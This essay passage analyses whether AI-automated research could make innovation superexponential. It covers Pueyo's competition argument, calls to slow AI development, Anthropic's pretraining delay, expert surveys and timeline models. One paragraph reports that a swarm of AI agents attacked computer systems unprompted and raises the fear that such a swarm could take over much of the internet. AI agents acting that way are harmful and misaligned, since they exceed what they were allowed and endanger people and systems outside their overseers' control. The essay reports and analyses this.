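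This calculation assumes that every innovation needs about the same amount of attention, which is doubtful. Most patents need no new rules, while governments have been dealing with nuclear fission for decades. Institutions also sometimes respond well. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict them in 1987. Pueyo acknowledges that industry phased out CFCs without major disruption. But if innovation had been ten times as fast, the 13 years between the warning and the treaty would have brought as much new technology as 130 years at the old pace.

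Individuals also have limits. Pueyo pointed to the growing pressure on workers to keep adapting and the effort firms put into capturing people's attention. If firms learn to use attention the way they learn to cut costs, their ability to shape what people want will grow exponentially, at least until it reaches some limit.

### Competition and automated decisions

When decisions become too complex or too frequent for people, a firm can let software make them. Pueyo thought competition would force firms to do this, and that the decisions would become harder and harder to understand. The economy might then develop in directions unrelated to human interests.

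In his earlier paper on superintelligence, Pueyo explains how this could happen even if AI always did what its programmers intended. He imagined extremely capable AI in an economy where governments leave markets almost entirely alone. A firm's retained earnings are what remains of its output after wages, payments to owners and lenders, depreciation and taxes. Firms that retain more can invest more, so they tend to outgrow the others. Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays 4% to its owners and reinvests 6%, while the other reinvests everything. The second firm will be about twice as large as the first after 20 years and more than six times as large after 50.

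Over time, this process would favour firms that replaced their managers with AI, paid workers only enough to live on, and had no human owners to pay. Firms would sell mostly to other firms, and the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone. Pueyo saw an early sign in the stock market, where automated systems were making half to two thirds of US share trades by the mid-2010s.

The handover of decisions is the more convincing part of this argument, because a firm that waits for a committee can easily lose business to one that doesn't. The disappearance of human owners is less plausible, because shareholders can insist on dividends, and a law that makes every competitor pay the same tax or wage puts none of them at a disadvantage. Pueyo replied that global competition makes such laws hard to keep, and that nobody knew how to write rules for AI software. He also compared people living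 off the profits of far more capable firms to parasites, which usually survive only by breeding quickly. The comparison adds little, because property rights depend on law.

### An economy based on sufficiency

Pueyo proposed slowing innovation to a pace at which people and institutions could adapt, and removing the pressures that drive firms to grow. He wanted an economy based on solidarity and on sufficiency, which means aiming for enough rather than more. This is the programme of the degrowth movement, which expects output in rich countries to fall for a time but doesn't seek a shrinking economy for its own sake.

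Pueyo doubted that regulation alone could control firms that were evolving in harmful directions, so he also proposed changing which firms succeed. One tool was the "common good balance sheet", a published set of scores for a firm's social and environmental performance. Customers, investors and public bodies could use it to favour firms that paid good wages and used few resources. He suggested adding a score for how dangerous a firm's software was.

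If institutions adapt as slowly as Pueyo assumed, they are unlikely to replace the basis of the economy, as he proposed, before AI becomes superintelligent. He warned that the point of no return might come well before that. He hoped that rich and powerful people would support the change once they realised that AI could replace them too. Some people in the AI industry have since asked for a slowdown, but mostly to make AI safe rather than to end economic growth.

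### Preparing early

In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who both work on preparing for advanced AI, accepted that progress might become extremely fast and considered what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological development into a decade. At that pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink to about eight months.

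They expected large benefits, including longer lives and material abundance, and so did not want to give up growth. They argued instead for starting work early on problems such as new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and the legal status of digital minds. More capable AI could help with some of these problems later, but it would come too late for others, because a small group that had already gained control of the best AI could refuse to share it.

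*The Limits to Growth* also calls for preparation before a technology arrives, despite the disagreement about growth. Early preparation is easier to begin than a new economic system because a government can draft an emergency plan without waiting for its competitors. But people have to guess which problems will come up, and a plan does not remove the competitive pressure to ignore it.

### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

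The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that faster invention would not bring equally fast change. They see AI as a "normal technology", the kind that organisations take years or decades to learn to use. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. On this view, institutions would have time to adjust, and people could remain in control.

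Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a burst of invention would transform the whole economy at once, but it may only postpone the faster pace. Suppose AI produces ten times as many promising drugs, and testing each one takes ten years. Patients see no change for a decade, and then ten times as many new drugs arrive each year. Regulators get a valuable ten years' warning, but they eventually have to handle the faster pace. Adoption slows the pace permanently only if some step has a fixed capacity, for example because a limited number of patients are available for trials.

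Slow adoption also protects institutions only where the innovator must wait for them. A drug company can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it and doctors prescribe it, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they act so slowly.

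Attackers don't have to wait for their victims to adopt anything either. Another essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), described an incident earlier in the year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without anyone asking them to. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His timing is a guess, but the incident does show that AI can affect organisations that never chose to use it.

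Competition can shorten the wait elsewhere. A bank may want years to test an automated system, but will be less willing to wait if its rivals already use one. Pueyo's argument is therefore strongest in lightly regulated markets where speed wins business, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is strongest where the law, physical equipment or customers' caution slows every competitor.

### What people have asked governments to do

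Many people who build AI now share some of these worries. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", which is close to Pueyo's view of competition.

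In September a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic published a longer warning. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance) summarises what they recommended to governments:

- **Find out what is happening.** Place auditors inside AI companies, and require the companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving.
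- **Develop ways to slow or stop it.** Set safety requirements and a speed limit on capabilities, prepare to shut down dangerous experiments, and work out how countries could verify an agreement to slow down.
- **Prepare society.** Make emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control over AI, and help citizens and courts to challenge harmful uses.

The AI pioneers whose warning Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* did not treat such an explosion as certain. They listed limited computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns among the things that could prevent one. They argued for acting now because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. The visibility measures would be useful even without an explosion, because they would give outsiders the data they currently lack on the pace of research.

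The proposals also partly answer Pueyo's doubt that anyone could write rules for AI. A government can inspect a company, delay a training run or restrict how a new model is used without defining dangerous software. But it needs other governments to do the same if companies abroad could otherwise take the lead.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for US legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

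He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve alignment and to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. No security incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

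Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to study waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
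|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

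The six-week delay probably has so little effect in the model because other research continues, so the training run can use six weeks' worth of better methods when it starts. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, but the delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the modelled delay is less than half of that.

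A waiting period also sets a minimum generation time for the loop in which each new model helps build the next. Ord's theorem implies that this minimum rules out singular growth through the loop, but not very fast growth.

All these estimates depend on one group's model of how AI research speeds up, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure only lost time. Six weeks spent making a model harder to steal could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

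None of the measures comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. He called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a lot for Anthropic to give up, but a legislature can easily take longer than that to hold its first hearing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

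## When do expert surveys expect it?

How long governments have to prepare depends on when AI will be able to do most research. Pueyo wrote in 2019 that most experts expected substantial progress in AI "after some decades". In surveys from 2023 and 2026, the typical respondent still expected AI to match or beat people at nearly all work near the middle of the century. But AI has already reached some milestones in mathematics and coding years or decades earlier than the same respondents predicted.

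### Where "some decades" came from

Pueyo cited two works for the phrase. One of them, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Respondents named the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They also estimated the chance that superintelligence, which greatly surpasses every human in most professions, would follow within 2 years and within 30. The table gives the median answers.

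| Group | Replies | HLMI 50% likely by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
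| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities like a person's. People at the AGI conferences were the most likely to reply, and they supplied 42% of the answers, which pulled the overall median towards theirs. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. Those authors expected HLMI ten years later than the AGI group did, and gave superintelligence only a 50% chance of following within 30 years.

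Some sceptics did not take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and some picked very late ones. Both averages exclude people who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for the 50% date, but about a sixth did for the 90% date, so the published 90% median of 2075 makes the group look more confident than it was.

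Pueyo's other source was a magazine article, Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which contains no new survey. It defends Bostrom against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had asked fellows of an AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell answered that this matched Bostrom's results, since most of his respondents also thought the chance of human-level machines would take more than 25 years to reach 50%. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", and he and Dafoe argued that a distant risk could still deserve attention.

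"After some decades" was therefore a fair summary of what experts had said, but most of the evidence came from one small survey. That survey was also about machines that do most jobs, whereas Pueyo's argument depends only on machines that do most of the work of innovation.

### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have since surveyed many more researchers. They used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines must be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone would use such machines.

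*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, which drew 352 replies from 1,634 authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 round had about 700 participants, according to AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which was extended to six conferences and journals and drew 2,778 replies, from 15% of the people contacted.

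| Round | Participants | HLMI 50% likely by | All occupations automatable, 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Inviting people from more conferences does not explain the change, because participants from the original two answered much like the rest. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If new evidence about particular abilities had changed people's minds, those dates should have moved more, so ChatGPT may just have made human-level AI easier to imagine.

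AI Impacts also ran a survey round in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon. The AI Impacts blog still listed no results at the start of 2026.

### Every task or every occupation?

In the 2023 round, the forecast dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour are 69 years apart, even though the two describe almost the same situation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation.

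Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several:

- Only the people who answered about HLMI had instructions to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who answered about full automation first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to choose later dates.
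- The word "occupation" may have made some people think of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines.

The way AI Impacts combines answers probably widens the gap. It fits a probability curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Suppose 60% of respondents are sure a milestone will come by 2060 and 40% are sure it will take centuries. The average probability is 60% in 2060, so the published 50% date is 2060 or earlier. If the proportions are reversed, the average stays at 40% for centuries. A modest change in the number of sceptics can therefore move the 50% date by centuries. The dates for a 10% chance, which depend much less on the sceptics, are only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

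Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. The full-automation date is the less stable of the two dates. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. It is a poor guide to when AI might take over research, because one hard-to-automate occupation anywhere in the economy is enough to delay it.

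### When will AI do research?

The 2023 participants also expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2035, and to research and write one by 2042. They expected it to be able to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish by 2045, and to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050.

The participants evidently thought research was one of the harder things to automate. They expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper only five years before it could do every task. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or science (77), ahead of healthcare and management. They may have overrated the difficulty of their own work, and they may have been influenced by having just considered AI researcher as an example.

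If research is automated last, machines will already do nearly all other work when AI that improves innovation arrives, and the investment loop can start at the same time. If research is automated early, the software loop may begin while people still do most other work.

### What would follow HLMI?

The surveys come closest to Pueyo's claim when they ask what would happen after HLMI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording and the answers. One group of participants estimated how likely it was that the pace of technological improvement worldwide would rise dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten". Another estimated the chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were:

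| | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These figures on HLMI's effects have barely changed since 2016, when three of the four were the same and the last was 50%. Over the same period, AI researchers have greatly changed their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

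These answers imply rough dates for a dramatic speed-up. Suppose someone thinks HLMI is 50% likely by 2047 and that, whenever it arrives, the speed-up is 20% likely within two years and 80% likely within thirty. They must then think the speed-up is at least 10% likely by 2049 and at least 40% likely by 2077. The typical AI researcher in 2023 therefore considered much faster innovation quite likely this century, but did not expect it to follow HLMI immediately.

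Another 299 participants read a short version of the intelligence explosion argument. It held that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would speed up, and that within five years this feedback "could" make progress more than ten times as fast. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of participants |
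|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median answer again stayed at about even odds in all three rounds. Opinion was spread almost evenly across the scale, so the median does not reflect a consensus that the odds are 50–50. The argument also combines two claims, so someone who accepts that AI would speed up research but doubts that a tenfold rise could happen in five years might well answer "unlikely". Because the wording was only "could", someone who answered "likely" did not necessarily expect an explosion.

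Participants' answers also implied doubt about the value of extra research labour. They estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. Halving the fall in computing costs came out as mattering most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms as mattering least. If they were right, an unlimited supply of AI researchers on fixed hardware would achieve less than the simple software model implies. However, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

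### A panel of experts and superforecasters

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore surveys both experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in 2025. It includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

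The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts about AGI from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

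These dates are earlier than they would be if they didn't assume that AGI comes this century. If that assumption is 80% likely to be true, a 50% chance by 2050 under it is only a 40% chance overall. For an expert with these median views, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

This is surprisingly late. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which includes physical work, by 2047. The LEAP experts gave a later date for AI that only has to do office work, even though they answered after three more years of rapid progress. One explanation is that the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between such groups. Another is that a majority might take years to agree that AGI exists.

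Panellists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The average expert gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. The last two add up to about one chance in three that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, which in Hanson's history of growth began an era in which the economy doubled hundreds of times as fast as before. However, a technology can be that important without making growth superexponential.

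Both groups had raised their ratings since the summer of 2025. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did and ended up with similar ratings.

### What economists expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to consider three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or even days. This scenario is very close to Pueyo's general second-order innovation.

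The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, economists gave the "rapid" scenario a 14% chance. That probably understates the chance they would give to automated research alone, because the scenario also includes robots that can work in any home or factory. If AI could automate research but robots lagged behind, respondents might choose the "moderate" scenario.

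With no scenario assumed, the economists' median forecast was that US output would grow 2.5% a year. Under the rapid scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5%. At that rate the economy would double in about 20 years instead of 28, but the US has grown that fast before, most recently in the decade to 2001. Their 80% interval ran from 1% to 7%. Even the top of that range is far below the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu considered.

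The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little change:

- AI would spread slowly and unevenly, and industries that still depend on people would hold back the rest.
- Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build.
- The population is ageing, immigration is falling, and trade wars or conflicts could reduce growth.
- No developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10% a year.

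These are good reasons to expect ordinary growth in 2030, but they are weaker for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt the AI of the rapid scenario. The last reason is weaker still, because no economy has ever had machines that could do nearly all its research. Some economists also thought that many people might stop working, which would lower output even if technology improved quickly. GDP growth is also an indirect measure of innovation, and could stay modest while some technologies advanced very fast.

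Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public made similar forecasts about AI itself, giving the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61%, 62%, 55% and 59% respectively. Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variation in the economic forecasts came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. Respondents were divided over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, which depends largely on the bottlenecks and feedback loops that growth models try to describe.

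### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in a question can move these dates by decades. In the 2023 survey, half the participants were given probabilities and estimated the year by which HLMI would be that likely to exist. The other half were given years and estimated the probability that HLMI would exist by then. The first format put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight when it combines them, but nobody knows which is more accurate.

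Definitions also vary. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about AI able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, and AI Impacts asked about every task. Differences in dates between surveys may therefore reflect different definitions rather than different opinions.

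In LEAP's first survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been closest to the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. The two can be very different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would all see no chance of most of the panel choosing it.

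Low response rates are probably a smaller problem. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were about 30% less likely to take part, but seniority made little difference to opinions about whether HLMI would turn out extremely badly. Where people had studied mattered more for the dates, as participants who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

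Several forecasts about research have already proved far too slow. The 2023 participants expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2050. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A mathematician disputes the credit for the method. In 2025, the LEAP experts estimated the chance that AI would at least help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 30% or less, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

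Shorter-range forecasts have done little better. In late 2025 the LEAP panel predicted AI scores on a set of very hard programming problems, as a sign of how soon AI might improve itself. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This evidence is limited because the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means solving five.

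In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median date for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. If this measure kept doubling every 131 days, the pace Tadepalli estimated for METR's time horizons, it would pass eight hours around November 2026.

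Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people make them. Their own respondents put it about 27 years away, and both the 2023 participants and the 2026 LEAP experts put it 24 years away. Such answers may partly mean "not soon, but perhaps in my lifetime".

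The forecasts that failed concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work and AI has improved fastest. The failures are therefore good evidence that survey forecasts for automating checkable research are too late. They are weaker evidence about forecasts for HLMI, which also requires judgement and physical skill.

### The missing question

No survey has asked about second-order innovation by name, and none of the answers shows whether growth would be superexponential. The AI Impacts question about a tenfold rise comes closest, but technology could start improving ten times as fast and then stay at that pace, which would be faster exponential growth. A tenfold rise over thirty years also requires the growth rate to increase by only about 8% a year, much slower than a tenfold rise over two years.

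Even in the LEAP survey on AI research, most questions were about indirect signs, such as benchmark scores, the hiring of junior staff, and how soon three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance of there being three such companies by the end of 2032. These companies would show that AI can replace a lot of labour, but they could become that valuable without improving the process of innovation.

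METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer in a small pilot, where they asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate after several hypothetical developments. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but a larger survey could use the same approach and ask whether the growth rate would still be rising several years after AI took over research. People at AI companies have the most direct experience, but Anthropic had details of forecasts removed from METR's published assessment.

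## When do forecasting models expect it?

Forecasters can also estimate a date by extending a measured trend to the point where AI could automate research. Most of these dates are much earlier than those in the surveys, and they moved even earlier during 2026.

### From a trend to a date

The method has three steps:

1. **Choose a measure.** It needs a record long enough to show a trend.
2. **Extend the trend to a milestone.** The forecaster decides what value would be enough to automate AI research, and calculates when the trend will get there.
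3. **Add feedback.** As AI takes over research, progress speeds up, so later milestones come sooner than the original trend implies.

Early forecasters measured computing power and compared it with the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

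A newer measure is how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the excess of this speed-up over 1 grows exponentially, since a speed-up of 1 means that AI is no help. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubled every 5 months, and that a company could do without human engineers once the speed-up reached 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

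The date depends more on the present speed-up than on the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Lowering the present speed-up from 2 to 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered possible, adds almost two years. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a present speed-up of 4 and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to May 2027. Kokotajlo thought the staff were probably overestimating.

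### The AI Futures model

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In April 2025 the group published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. Its later forecasts use these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
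| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The second milestone is the closest to the full automation that the software loop assumes. The model simulates two ways AI helps to reach it. Faster coding lets a company test more ideas, and better "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, makes each test more useful. Both improve the software, which makes the next AI better at coding and research.

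In August the AI Futures Project added to its forecasting model the time needed to train a new AI before its improvements can help with research. This delay, which is part of what Ord calls generation time, made very fast progress after automation less likely in the model. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, also worried about slow steps that the model leaves out, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI.

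### The time-horizon trend

The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. METR (2026) updated the trend in January and found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 196 days over the whole record (a factor of 3.6 a year), but every 131 days since 2023 (a factor of 6.9 a year). *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending and can no longer grow so quickly.

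The best models are now almost too capable for METR's tests to measure. When foxphilip described the trend in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* in the spring of 2026, the longest measured time horizon was 12 hours, already close to the maximum. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR is building longer tasks, but has to pay people to complete them for comparison.

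Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's time horizon was about 3 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives about one hour at the same rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released earlier in the year.

Some critics reject the measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's graph, according to *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*. The research writer Nathan Witkin thought errors in METR's method had compounded so much that no meaningful conclusion was possible.

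### Exponential or superexponential?

Even forecasters who accept the data disagree about how to extend them. Many expect time horizons to grow superexponentially because, as Todd explains, an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks lasting several weeks should also be able to do tasks lasting several months. A reader objected that a junior programmer who can add a major feature in a few weeks isn't automatically able to lead a million-line project for years.

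The table shows how much this matters by giving the number of years until the time horizon reaches several lengths, starting from 16 hours in spring 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time horizon | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
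| 1 working year | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 working years | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 working years | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Infinite | never | never | 3.6 |

The last two columns differ by only about seven weeks if an automated coder needs a time horizon of one month, but by more than two years if it needs a time horizon of 100 years. Nobody knows which value is right, and the AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite time horizon would be enough.

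The effect is larger in the full model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The range is probably so wide because the modellers also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so each doubling of the time horizon still needed in the 2030s takes longer.

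In August the group therefore gave most weight to the speed-up of engineers. It used time horizons and the leading company's revenue as alternatives, and all three measures gave similar dates.

### When a time horizon becomes infinite

Ord's more basic objection is that a time horizon resembles the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. This time becomes infinite for a system that stops making mistakes, even if the system is no more intelligent than a person.

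Suppose an AI has the same chance of ruining its work in each hour of a task, and this chance falls by one percentage point a year. The table gives the length of task it would complete half the time.

| Year | Chance of failure per hour | Time horizon | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14 hours | |
| 1 | 4% | 17 hours | 26% |
| 2 | 3% | 23 hours | 34% |
| 3 | 2% | 34 hours | 51% |
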